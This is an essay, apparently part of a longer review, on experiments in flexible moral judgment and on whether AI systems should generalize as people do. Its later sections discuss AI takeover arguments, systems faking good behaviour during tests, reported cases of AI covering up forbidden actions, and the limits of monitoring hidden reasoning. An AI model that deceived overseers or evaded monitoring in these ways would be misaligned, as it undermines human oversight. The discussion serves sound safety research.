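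Virtual bargaining means judging an act by asking what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Suppose going first is worth $20 to the hurried customer, and each of the nine people in line values a minute at $1. Someone who adds up outcomes would approve of her cutting, because a gain of $20 outweighs losses totaling $9. But the nine would not agree to lose a minute for nothing. Any payment between $1 and about $2.20 to each of them would leave all ten people better off, so on this test she may cut if she pays them, or offers something else they want.

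Economists often predict the result of a negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible. Levine, Chater and colleagues apply it to ten tokens that are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another. If the first person gets $x$ tokens, the total gain and the product of the gains are

$$x + 2(10-x) = 20 - x \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2x(10-x).$$

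The total is largest when $x = 0$, so maximizing it would give every token to the second person. The product is largest when $x = 5$, so bargainers would take five tokens each, even though this lowers the total from $20 to $15.

### Waiting for water

*Flexibility in Moral Cognition* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2022) used a video game to collect judgments about scenes that nobody could have met before. Eight characters line up for water, each wanting to fill a bucket and carry it back as fast as possible. Some maps have a single well, so only a line treats everyone's claim equally. Others have, for example, a long stream where all eight could fill their buckets at once, so those at the back are waiting for no reason. In each clip, one, several or all of the characters leave the line and head straight for the water. The table shows how often 58 people found it acceptable for a particular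 character to leave.

| Characters leaving the line | Line needed | Line not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 89% |
| Three or four | 57% | 97% |
| All eight | 72% | 95% |

Simple rule-following explained the judgments poorly, since every participant accepted leaving the line in at least one clip. Kwon and colleagues also tested whether people were just reacting to the delay that departures caused, and found that delay could not account for the difference between the two kinds of map. In a second experiment, with about 60 people, the other characters had to fix their choices in advance, so one departure couldn't start a rush, and the total time was the same in every clip. People still accepted leaving the line less often where the line was needed (20 percent) than where it wasn't (72 percent).

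Universalization can't be the whole explanation either. The number of characters who actually leave doesn't change what would happen if everyone felt free to leave, yet approval in the "line needed" column rises from 28 to 72 percent as more of them leave. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people may mind a violation less when fewer others are following the norm.

A third experiment used 13 maps, including some on which it was unclear whether a line was needed. One group judged whether leaving was acceptable, and another estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.84.

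Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then calculated the imagined outcome instead of asking people for it. Their program sent all eight characters toward the water by the shortest path, treating the others as moving obstacles, and compared the time they took with the time an orderly line would take. They also measured what actually happened in each clip when one character left the line. The table shows how well each measure predicted the average moral ratings of 49 people on 39 maps, and how well a model using only the other measures did. The model with all five measures reached 0.89.

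| Measure | Correlation by itself | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total time saved | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Universalizability | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Places others lost | −0.63 | 0.83 |
| Delay to others | −0.67 | 0.88 |
| Inequality of waits | 0.17 | 0.87 |

Adding up outcomes predicted people's judgments quite well here, and better than universalizability when each was used alone, but it failed on some maps. On one, characters went down a narrow path to a well two at a time, and the cutter slipped in behind a pair. This saved time overall, made the waits more equal and hardly delayed anyone, but people still thought it was wrong. If everybody had headed for the path, they would have blocked one another. This map is better evidence for universalization than the table, where the measures overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. In the full model, for instance, greater inequality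 seems to make cutting more acceptable.

A more careful rule account could also explain much of this. The water experiments refute only the crudest version, "never leave a line". Anyone could have learned the rule "don't get ahead of someone who is waiting for the same thing" from ordinary queues, and that rule permits walking to an empty well. "Places others lost" works much like this rule because it counts only people who are going to the same water source. Leaving "places others lost" out weakened the model slightly more than leaving out universalizability did.

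### Painting a neighbour's house

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested virtual bargaining on a case with only two parties. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. Each of 360 people saw either one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a threat by the stranger to kill Hank's son, and judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated how much Hank would want to be paid to allow the same damage to his own property.

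Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the compensation people would demand. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect. A more lenient rule, on which greater damage is a worse violation, predicts only the effect of compensation. But about 60 percent of participants rejected every request, as the strict rule requires. The bargaining account therefore describes how a minority made exceptions. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of the others may also have been bargaining, but gave great weight to keeping rules or imagined a neighbour whom no payment would satisfy. That is possible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

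If people judge by adding up outcomes, their approval should also rise with the offer and fall with the damage. To distinguish this explanation from bargaining, the researchers asked 163 people what Hank should do if the stranger offered him $1 million to paint Steve's house. Hank has picked Steve at random from the phone book, and has also read about Carol, whose house somebody painted by mistake.

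| What Hank should do | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Paint the house and give money to Steve only | 42% |
| Refuse | 42% |
| Paint it and give money to both | 10% |
| Paint it and keep the money | 4% |
| Paint it and give the money to charity | 2% |
| Paint it and give money to Carol only | 0% |

Someone who wanted to do the most good with the money should have chosen charity, and someone who simply cared about strangers would have had no reason to prefer Steve to Carol. But many people follow the rule that you should pay for what you damage, which favours Steve as much as bargaining does.

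A third experiment makes this explanation less likely. Some people read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree to have his house painted, while others read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even if he came out ahead. The first run, with 145 people, was inconclusive. In a second run with 582, those who read about the reasonable neighbour were clearly more likely to say that Hank should paint the house and share the money. A plain rule of compensation would treat both neighbours alike, so at least some people were considering what this particular neighbour would accept.

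### Giving way now for a favour later

Real queues involve more people and a greater variety of reasons. Awad and colleagues had already found, in their study of delis, bathrooms and airports, that neither the plain rule nor a single exception explained people's judgments. In the version published in 2024, they compared standard machine learning methods with a model of how people weigh the features of a situation, and that model predicted people's judgments more accurately. This suggests that building in some structure helps, though it doesn't show that the structure concerns purposes or agreements.

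White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, model the agreement as a repeated game. If people met in a queue only once, nobody who was purely self-interested would let another person go first. But people queue again and again, and each is sometimes the one in a hurry, so everyone may gain from a practice of letting urgent cases through. According to a result from research on queues, the practice can last if

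$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{c_L}{c_H-c_L}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $c_H$ is the cost of waiting to a person in urgent need, $c_L$ is the cost to anyone else, and $\alpha$ is the share of people in urgent need. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much people value a future turn compared with the present one. The table gives the smallest $\delta$ that satisfies the condition in each of four cases.

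| Cost of waiting when urgent | Half of people urgent | One in ten urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the ordinary cost | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Five times the ordinary cost | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The practice is easiest to sustain when urgent people have much more to lose than others, and when urgency is neither very common nor very rare. People who are not in a hurry have to give way constantly if nearly everyone else is, and they will seldom need the favour themselves if urgency is rare.

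The rarer a reason for cutting in line is, the easier it is to justify by universalization, because less harm results if everybody who has it cuts, but the harder it is for self-interested people in the game to keep up the agreement. An emergency that affects one person in a thousand is as easy to accommodate as the fivefold burden in the "half of people" column only if waiting is about a thousand times as bad for that person as usual.

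White and colleagues tested the model on stories about children lining up for a snack in a classroom. One girl has already had her snack and wants a napkin. One boy waited his turn, but half the cookies in his bag are crushed. Another girl left the line to play with some toys and wants to go to the front. The first study had 48 adults and the second had 200. Some rated how bad it would be for the child to wait and how often such situations arise, and White and colleagues used these ratings as inputs to the formula.

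The model in the first study combined the game with a simple test of purpose, which was whether cutting would get the child a snack. The second study added a finer comparison between what the child had already received and how long the child had waited. The boy with the crushed cookies has waited a full turn for half a reward, so letting him cut would bring his reward back in line with his wait.

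The researchers compared models by BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better. In the first study, the combined model scored −21.2, the purpose test alone −12.5, and the game alone 0.9, so the purpose test contributed more to the fit than the game did. An ordinary regression on the same ratings, without the game's formula, scored −16.1. In the second study, the full model scored 10.5 to 16.0 points lower than the regression. These margins are fairly small for such a specific theory. White and colleagues didn't test strict rule-following or adding up outcomes as separate models, although a strict rule could not explain why people accepted cutting in some stories and not in others. They also fitted the models to average answers, though they acknowledged that people clearly differed in how they judged.

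### Rules as cheap approximations to agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues combine these mechanisms in a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is a family of philosophical views on which an act is right if the people it affects would agree to it, and "resource-rational" means making good use of limited time and effort. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate about every case. That is hardly ever practical, so people imagine or recall an agreement instead of reaching one, and they settle on general standards that cover many cases. The table applies the theory to the coffee shop.

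| What the agreement covers | Actually negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one case | Ask the people in line | Virtual bargaining | Recall that the line let someone through last week |
| How much each person's interests count | Discuss whose time matters most | Ask whether the others would feel slighted | Apply the usual weights and add up |
| Which acts are allowed | Settle on a rule for the shop | Universalization | Follow "no cutting" |

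On this theory, "no cutting" is a quick and usually accurate guess at what the people in line would agree to. Earlier writers had proposed instead that moral rules are shortcuts to the greatest total welfare. The two proposals differ on cases such as promises. Most people think you should keep a promise unless the person you made it to releases you, even if breaking it would do slightly more good overall.

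The theory predicts that people will put more effort into a judgment when the case is unusual, the stakes are high, or they expect to gain by reopening the question. It is less clear how they could know that a rule is about to fail. To check, they would have to work out what the parties would agree to, which is the effort the rule was supposed to save. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues concede that this problem has no straightforward solution, and suggest that the strangeness of a case may itself prompt people to think harder.

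*Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins to turn the theory into a probabilistic model. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the theory as a guide for AI systems.

### Objections from other researchers

In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos objects to the theory's ranking of mental processes from careful and effortful to quick and rough, with people moving up the ranking when they have the resources to. He argues that the processes may be less hierarchical than this. Different processes can give conflicting answers, people prefer some kinds of judgment to others, and quick stored answers keep their influence. Mental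 capacity alone therefore doesn't determine which process people use.

The house-painting results give him some support. When a stranger offered Hank $1 million to paint Steve's house blue, 42 percent of people said Hank should refuse, even though the case was very unusual and a lot of money was at stake. However, the great majority thought Hank could break the rule when his son would otherwise die, as the theory predicts for very high stakes.

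Mullen and Bauman, in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, question how well people can imagine a negotiation. Research on real negotiations shows that egocentrism and other limits make people poor at simulating the other side. People may still approximate an agreement, as the theory holds, but they may do so inaccurately. Someone may sincerely conclude that the people in line would let her through when they would not.

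In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier raise an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that other moral theories can be combined with limited mental resources in the same way. People trying to maximize total welfare would also need rules that take little effort to apply, and would sometimes override them. If so, contractualism's ability to explain both rules and exceptions is little evidence for it. Cases where agreement and total welfare favour different choices, such as the choice between Steve and charity, provide better evidence, but there are still few of them.

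The theory also needs to specify which agreement people imagine. In the footbridge case from the previous section, the large man would never agree to be pushed in front of the trolley. But if all six people had to choose a policy before knowing which of them would be on the bridge, each would have a five in six chance of being on the track, and so would have reason to agree to the push. Contractualist philosophers have defended both kinds of agreement. Unless psychologists decide in advance which kind they mean, the theory can fit either judgment.

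The theory's proponents reply to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026). They say the commentaries have clarified the theory's limits, and they revise the theory in response.

### Where learning from examples predicts something else

The two views mostly agree about ordinary cases. Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that people learn many rules by watching others and usually just apply them. Their predictions differ when the examples suggest one answer and the rule's purpose suggests another.

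The farm worker in the earlier example sees the farmer scold somebody for opening a gate. If she generalizes from the example alone, she will conclude that she may leave an open gate open. If she knows that the gate keeps the sheep in, she should close it, and she should open it if there is a fire in the field. But the farmer might have given the same scolding after painting the gate, because nobody should touch it, and then she should leave it as it is.

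Under the size principle, ten scoldings for opening gates should favour the narrow rule much more strongly than one does. But if the worker already knows what the rule is for, she should learn almost nothing about open gates or fires from the nine scoldings after the first.

No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions against each other. The studies of water, house-painting and snacks compared agreement or purpose with fixed rules, outcomes, preferences or regressions, and none included a learner that infers a rule's scope from violations. Awad and colleagues' machine learning methods come closest, but they predicted people's verdicts on line-cutting, which is a different task from inferring a new rule from a few scoldings.

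A direct test would show people either one scolding or ten, and tell half of each group about the sheep and the other half about the paint. Their answers about the open gate should depend on the story if they reason from purposes, and on the number of scoldings if they reason only from examples. Purposes and examples could both matter when nobody explains the rule, because a learner can use the scoldings to choose between possible purposes. The size principle would then apply to purposes instead of sets of acts.

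## Should AI systems generalize as people do? The two positions

A farmer who scolds a new worker for opening a gate doesn't list everything else he would mind. He still leaves her alone with the sheep, because he expects her to extend the lesson roughly as he would. If the field catches fire, she will probably open the gate, and he has never had to test her on that.

Anyone who deploys an AI system has to let it handle, unsupervised, cases it wasn't tested on. Some researchers think this is reasonable only if the system generalizes as people do. Others think a system can be safe and predictable without being much like a person.

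### The argument from predictability

The case for matching human generalization begins with how overseers predict what a system will do. They check a sample of its answers, then guess the rest by imagining what a person who had learned the same lessons would do. Those guesses will be accurate if the system generalizes as people do, but may be badly wrong otherwise.

The two kernels compared earlier give a small example. An overseer who expects a straight line might not notice from tests between 1 and 3 that a system uses the smooth kernel, and its answers further out would then surprise her. If both had used the same kernel, they would have agreed at every input, including new ones.

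In that case she can predict the system's answer, but that answer may be wrong. If the true function levels off after 3, a system that shares her kernel will be as wrong at 10 as she is, and its answer won't surprise her.

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, argue for teams in which people and AI systems work together. They consider generalization a crucial and often overlooked part of alignment, which means making AI systems act according to people's preferences. The 25 authors come from AI and cognitive science, and the paper grew out of a seminar they held in May 2024. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, according to Bielefeld University's *humans and machines learn differently* (2025).

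In their view, people learn from a few examples, combine familiar parts in new ways and cope well with unfamiliar conditions. Systems that learn statistical patterns can handle far more data, but they are reliable only in areas the data cover. Outside those areas, they may behave very differently from what people expect. The best-known case is adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them even though people still recognize what they show.

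Ilievski and colleagues think it is generally enough for an AI system's outputs to match human concepts, even if the system doesn't think like a person. How the system reaches its outputs starts to matter when it and a person disagree, for instance when a system diagnoses one type of tumour and a doctor diagnoses another. The doctor then needs the system's reasons in terms she can compare with her own, such as concepts and causes.

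That works for outputs somebody looks at, but the argument from predictability is mainly about outputs nobody has looked at yet. For those, a similar process would be one of the better reasons to expect similar outputs. So it seems hard to ask for matching outputs in new cases without caring how the system produces them.

### Same judgments, same errors, same motives

Calling an AI system "human-like" can mean at least three things. Suppose a system managing the line at a deli lets a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first.

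An AI system may make the same judgments as people, letting through the customers they would. It may also make the same errors, such as judging that a property of robins is more likely to hold for all birds than for ostriches. Or it may have the same motives, meaning whatever inside the system makes it choose one action over another. A person lets the diabetic through out of concern for her, while the system may do so only because testers rewarded that sort of answer.

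A system can resemble people in one of these ways without resembling them in the others. It could agree with people about who should go first in every queue that anyone tests, yet have quite different motives. Two people with the same benevolent motives, meanwhile, may disagree about who should go first.

Matching people's errors can make a system less useful as a check on their work. Suppose a doctor and a system each miss one tumour in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one tumour in a hundred gets past both of them. If the system makes exactly the doctor's errors, ten in a hundred do, and the system catches nothing the doctor missed. Ilievski and colleagues value this kind of difference between people and machines, noting that a human expert can easily catch some of the false statements that language models make up.

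But a doctor who has to decide which scans to leave to the system alone wants to know where it fails. She can roughly predict this if it has trouble with the same scans she does. If its failures follow a pattern she has never seen in a colleague, she could leave it the very scans it gets wrong. So a system that shares her errors is easier for her to predict but less useful for catching her mistakes.

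### Imitative generalization

In 2020 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to give machine learning a human prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, described a simplified version called "imitative generalization".

One worry concerns systems that know more than their trainers. Trainers can only mark answers to questions they can answer themselves. A system could get full marks by answering truthfully or by answering as its trainers would. These two policies differ only when the trainers are wrong or don't know the answer, which is when people most need the system. A system that learned the second policy would be human-like in an unhelpful way, because it would share its trainers' errors.

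The training data doesn't fully determine which policy a system learns, so the result depends on the neural network's inductive bias, which nobody chose because it leads to sensible generalizations. Christiano wanted the result to depend instead on people's sense of what is plausible.

Barnes illustrates the method with two sets of dog photographs, one labelled and one unlabelled. Every husky in the labelled set stands on snow, but some in the unlabelled set stand on grass. The people who will do the labelling know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. The method has five steps.

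1. Write down a candidate body of background claims, $z$. Here it is a sheet of instructions for recognizing breeds.
2. Ask people how plausible $z$ is, and how likely each label in the first set would be if $z$ were true. There are far too many candidates and photographs to ask about them all, so train models to imitate both kinds of answer.
3. Search for the $z$ with the highest value of
$$\log P(z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, z),$$
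where $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ its label. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying the prior and the likelihood.
4. Give the winning $z$ to people, who use it to label a random sample of the second set.
5. Train a final model to imitate those people, and let it label the rest of the second set.

The final model never has to extrapolate from snow to grass, because the people in the fourth step do that and its training sample comes from the same set as the photographs it will label.

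To illustrate the search, suppose people give one instruction sheet a prior probability of 1 in 100 and another a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that someone following either sheet would give each of 100 labelled photographs its correct label with probability 0.95.

| Instructions | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big fluffy dogs that resemble wolves | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
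| Dogs in pictures with a white lower half are huskies | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |

The sheets fit the photographs equally well, so the prior decides between them, and it favors the sheet about wolves by 1,000 to 1. But snow is easier to recognize than a breed. If people following the snow sheet were right with probability 0.99, and there were 200 photographs, the totals would be −14.9 for wolves and −13.5 for snow, so the snow sheet would win. A human prior can break a tie, but enough data will outweigh it. A better sheet would say that huskies resemble wolves and that the huskies in the first set all happen to stand on snow. People would find that plausible, it would fit the labels at least as well, and nobody using it would check for snow when labeling a husky on grass, but the search would still have to find such a sheet.

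The main objection, which Christiano raised himself, is that the method may not be competitive with plain training. Searching for a good $z$ looks harder than fitting a network directly to the data, so a developer who skipped the search could have a more capable system sooner. Christiano regarded this as a machine learning problem and was fairly optimistic about solving it.

He was more troubled that when $z$ is a few pages of instructions, the final model is only as good as a person who has read them, and probably worse than one who has spent years looking at dogs. He suggested letting $z$ grow to the size of a library and having AI systems debate what it implies for each case, so that people need to read only short passages. People would still have to judge whether the whole library is plausible, which seems much harder than judging a passage.

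Words may also be a poor way to express what a network has learned. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling photographs from written instructions, who would have to work through each photograph pixel by pixel. It would help if $z$ included a neural network with notes saying which parts detect floppy ears or fluffy coats. But somebody could write "husky" beside the part that detects snow, and the network would fit the labels just as well. People would have to notice that this part receives no information about ears or fur. They probably could for dogs, but Barnes doubts the same approach would work as well for protein folding, where people have few expectations to draw on.

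Christiano and Barnes didn't present a working version of the method, and Barnes calls it a research proposal more than an algorithm. Christiano also accepts that the final model could fail in rare cases that never come up in training. The method is meant to ensure that the model at least aims at the right answers.

### Extending concepts as people would on reflection

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a different reason for wanting AI systems to generalize as people do in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. AI systems will have to apply concepts such as "honest" and "harmless" in situations that no person has faced. Philosophers do something similar when they propose a definition of knowledge, test it on unusual cases, and revise the definition or their verdicts until the two agree. Carlsmith therefore sees philosophy as a tool for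 generalizing beyond familiar cases, and he wants AI systems to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith suspects that some concepts, especially ethical ones, have no single correct extension to new cases. If so, AI systems can't simply aim to extend them correctly. For example, people could extend their existing moral practice in several consistent ways to decide whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. They care which conclusion they reach, even if they can't say exactly what their method is. A system with a different, equally consistent method could reach a conclusion that people reject, and nobody could point to a mistake in its reasoning. Teaching it the human method might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

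He is asking AI systems to make the judgments people would reach after careful thought, not to copy the errors people make along the way. Different people might still reach different conclusions, and he leaves open whose reflection should count.

A system needs both the capability to do this kind of philosophy and the disposition to act on it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability anyway, since they will be able to work out what people would conclude. He worries more about the disposition, which is hard to train because ethics has no experiment to show which answer was right.

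Manipulation is his main example of a concept where this could matter a great deal. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is a borderline case even between people. A very capable system could predict how people will react to each thing it might say, far better than a parent can with a child or an advertiser with a customer, so it would face borderline cases all the time. It couldn't always ask people what to do, because they might not understand the situation or there might not be time. It might also foresee that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no. To choose a fair wording, it would already need a view about what counts as manipulation.

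Carlsmith limits the claim. Some mistakes in extending a concept do no great harm, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that killing people or lying about one's aims is unacceptable. He wants developers to first build systems that avoid these obvious wrongs, then use those systems to help with the subtler problems. He admits that manipulation fits badly into this order, since people could already be talking every day with systems able to manipulate them.

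### Are alien motives fatal?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems built with current methods will have motives unlike any person's, and that everyone will die as a result. In the November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

1. Training rewards behaviour, so a system ends up with whatever tangle of strange drives happened to produce the rewarded behaviour.
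2. The world that such a system would most like to bring about is one that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and remake it to suit those drives.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent system with anything like current methods, the result will be a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument about generalization by comparing AI training with natural selection, which in a sense trained people to leave descendants. People's drives served that end well enough in the environment where they evolved. Then people invented condoms and ice cream, and it became clear that what they wanted was sex and certain tastes. In the same way, an AI system could behave well throughout training and pursue something else once it has new options.

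They also argue that today's systems shouldn't reassure us about superintelligent ones. A current system only occasionally meets situations radically unlike its training, whereas a superintelligent one would meet them constantly because it would have many more options. Among its many drives, at least one is likely to be insatiable, so it would always have some reason to acquire more matter and energy.

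Carlsmith accepts part of this. He finds it plausible that current methods produce strange motives, although he isn't sure. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have concepts like honesty early on, and training can attach motives to those concepts. Natural selection couldn't attach motives to reproductive fitness in this way, because our ancestors had no concept of it. He also grants that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in a system that reshapes the whole future to fit them.

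His main reply is that nobody needs to build such a system. He thinks the goal should be systems that follow instructions and reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. For that, a system's motives need to produce safe behaviour only in situations that it will actually meet and where it could do serious harm, so they don't have to generalize perfectly.

He compares this to recognizing cats. Image classifiers make strange mistakes on adversarial examples that don't fool people, but they still label most new cat pictures correctly. A system might likewise care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The system will be safe if those cases never arise, or if what it does in them is odd but not catastrophic. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little from one another, and we can often trust them anyway.

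The comparison with cats is less reassuring for a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans for making money, and only the 100 most profitable are dishonest. Using its concept of honesty, it classifies 999 plans correctly but mistakes one dishonest plan for an honest one. That accuracy would be excellent for a classifier, but this system then picks the most profitable plan it considers honest, which is the one it misclassified.

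Carlsmith considers this problem, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor", one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. (The other is giving the system's aversion to rogue actions the right weight, so that it neither takes them nor becomes too cautious to be useful.) He points out that a perfectly human concept of honesty wouldn't remove the problem, because a system might find a way to take over without lying. That seems right, so human-like motives are not sufficient for safety. They could still help, though, because overseers are more likely to think of loopholes in their own concept than in one they don't share. Carlsmith agrees that strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict.

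The two sides also disagree about how large the jump to dangerous situations has to be. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a system that becomes much more intelligent and gains dangerous options at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks developers could raise a system's intelligence while it has no dangerous options, test it extensively at that level, and only then give it more freedom. Developers could also keep training it on the kind of work it is doing. These measures would make the jump smaller, but only if developers are patient enough to take them.

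He is somewhat hopeful because current systems mostly follow instructions, even in fairly unfamiliar situations. In late 2025 he wrote that there had been no especially worrying case of a system going rogue in pursuit of alien goals. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, listed attacks by AI systems on real people's computers and attempts by systems to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents are a reason not to rely on current levels of good behaviour. They don't show that the systems had alien motives, because a system may break rules for an ordinary reason, such as finishing a task.

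Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have strange drives, and he wants earlier systems to help find an alternative quickly. He rejects the inference that "alien" systems must be "fatal", but he would prefer less alien ones.

### Other ways to know what a system will do

Carlsmith thinks that knowing a system does something the way people do is only one possible source of confidence. People predict many things that are nothing like them, such as the tides.

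Testing can also show how reliable a system is. If a system failed in 1 percent of cases, it would get through 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure only about 5 percent of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. An overseer who sees 300 successes can therefore be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 1 percent, without knowing anything about how the system works. To be equally sure that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million successes.

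The calculation holds only if later cases come from the same source as the tests and the system hasn't seen the tests before. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones, because material from the older tests had leaked into its training. A system that can tell when somebody is testing it might also behave well only during tests.

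Carlsmith's own plan relies heavily on tests. Developers first make sure that a system follows instructions, and isn't faking good behaviour, in situations where it couldn't succeed in going rogue. They study how systems generalize by training them on one kind of case and testing them on another, until the developers can predict what will happen in dangerous situations. They also write instructions that rule out rogue actions. The plan doesn't require the system to be human-like, but it does require a science of how strange systems generalize that is good enough to trust the first time a system is in a dangerous situation.

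Stated rules also make a system more predictable. Systems that use what Ilievski and colleagues call knowledge-informed methods work from an explicit model, such as a set of logical rules or causes. People can read the model and see what it implies for a new case. These methods work only where somebody can write such a model down, and so far they can do much less than language models.

Developers can also give a language model its rules in ordinary words, but then the model has to interpret them. If it is told not to open the gate, it has to work out whether the rule applies in a fire. Carlsmith's step of writing good instructions depends on the system reading them roughly as people would. So anyone who relies on instructions already assumes that the system extends at least some concepts as people do.

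Overseers might also look inside the system. According to Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may stop being enough, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to building tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

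One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many Jacobians to translate internal activity into words or parts of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that discards the kinds of activity that gave poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they caution that the results are preliminary.

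A readout of this kind consists of human words. If a system has the concept of schmonesty, the closest word is probably "honesty", and an overseer who sees that word will find nothing wrong. The lens could still reveal that a system is thinking about how to hide something, which would be very useful. But it is likely to be least informative where the system's concepts differ slightly from people's.

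### Does copying people cost ability?

Matching how people generalize could also limit what AI systems can do. In Christiano's simplest version of imitative generalization, for example, the final model is limited to what a person could learn from the instructions. If people have no useful expectations about a subject, copying them gives a system no guidance.

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe an experiment at Google DeepMind that suggests the opposite. They and their colleagues showed people and vision models three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat because they gave more weight to background colour and texture.

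The researchers wanted to train models on people's choices, but they had choices for only a few thousand images. Large models trained on so few images fit them too closely and lost much of what they had learned from earlier training. So the researchers added a small adjustable part to an existing model and trained only that part on the human data. They then used this model to generate millions of human-like choices about a million other images, and trained further models on those choices.

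The retrained models agreed with people much more often on several tests of similarity, and they were most uncertain about the choices that took people longest. They also became better at learning a new category from a single picture and at handling images unlike those they were trained on.

This is good evidence that matching human judgments doesn't always make a model less capable. But people had drawn up the new categories, such as kinds of animal and furniture, so a model that groups things as people do has an advantage. The results don't show whether human similarity judgments would help a model predict how a protein folds. The training also changed which things the models treat as alike, and that is different from giving them human motives.

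### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Ilievski and colleagues don't insist that systems reason like people. Carlsmith thinks a system with alien motives could be safe, but he still wants it to have human-like judgment about manipulation. Almost nobody on either side wants systems to copy every human error.

The two sides disagree about whether there is a human pattern worth copying. Both imitative generalization and human-like philosophy need someone's sense of what is plausible, or their considered verdict, as a standard. If people generalize in much the same way, and mostly well, developers have a definite target. If people differ widely or share serious mistakes, developers have to decide whom to copy and which mistakes to leave out, and the resulting system may no longer generalize as any overseer would expect.

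The other is whether matching people makes systems more predictable to those who oversee them. The kernel example suggests that it should, but the system and the overseer in that example matched perfectly, and real systems will match people only in part. If a system agrees with its overseer in every case she has seen, she may also trust it in the cases where it differs. She might be more careful with a system that is obviously strange.

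## Is there one human pattern, and is it worth copying?

If 65 percent of people judge a new case one way and 35 percent the other, an AI system that copies the majority perfectly will still surprise about a third of its overseers. If nearly everyone agrees but is wrong, the system's developer may not want it to copy them.

### How far people agree

People agree most when they extend straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatter plots, and they continued straight lines precisely and with little bias.

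People differ more on curves. In DeLosh's experiment, seven of the 36 students who learned the quadratic failed to extrapolate at one end or both, and some people keep separate, contradictory relationships for a single task. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, gave students 21 shrinking series of numbers and asked some of them what value each series would reach five years later. Students who guessed high on one series tended to guess high on others. Their consistency was between 0.47 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no consistency and 1 means the same ranking of students every time. Much of the difference between people is therefore not random error, and collecting more answers from each person wouldn't remove it.

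Navarro and colleagues found that people also differ greatly in how much they narrow a category as they see more examples. The enzyme ratings for vegetables were so inconsistent that a system trained on the average answer would have learned mostly noise.

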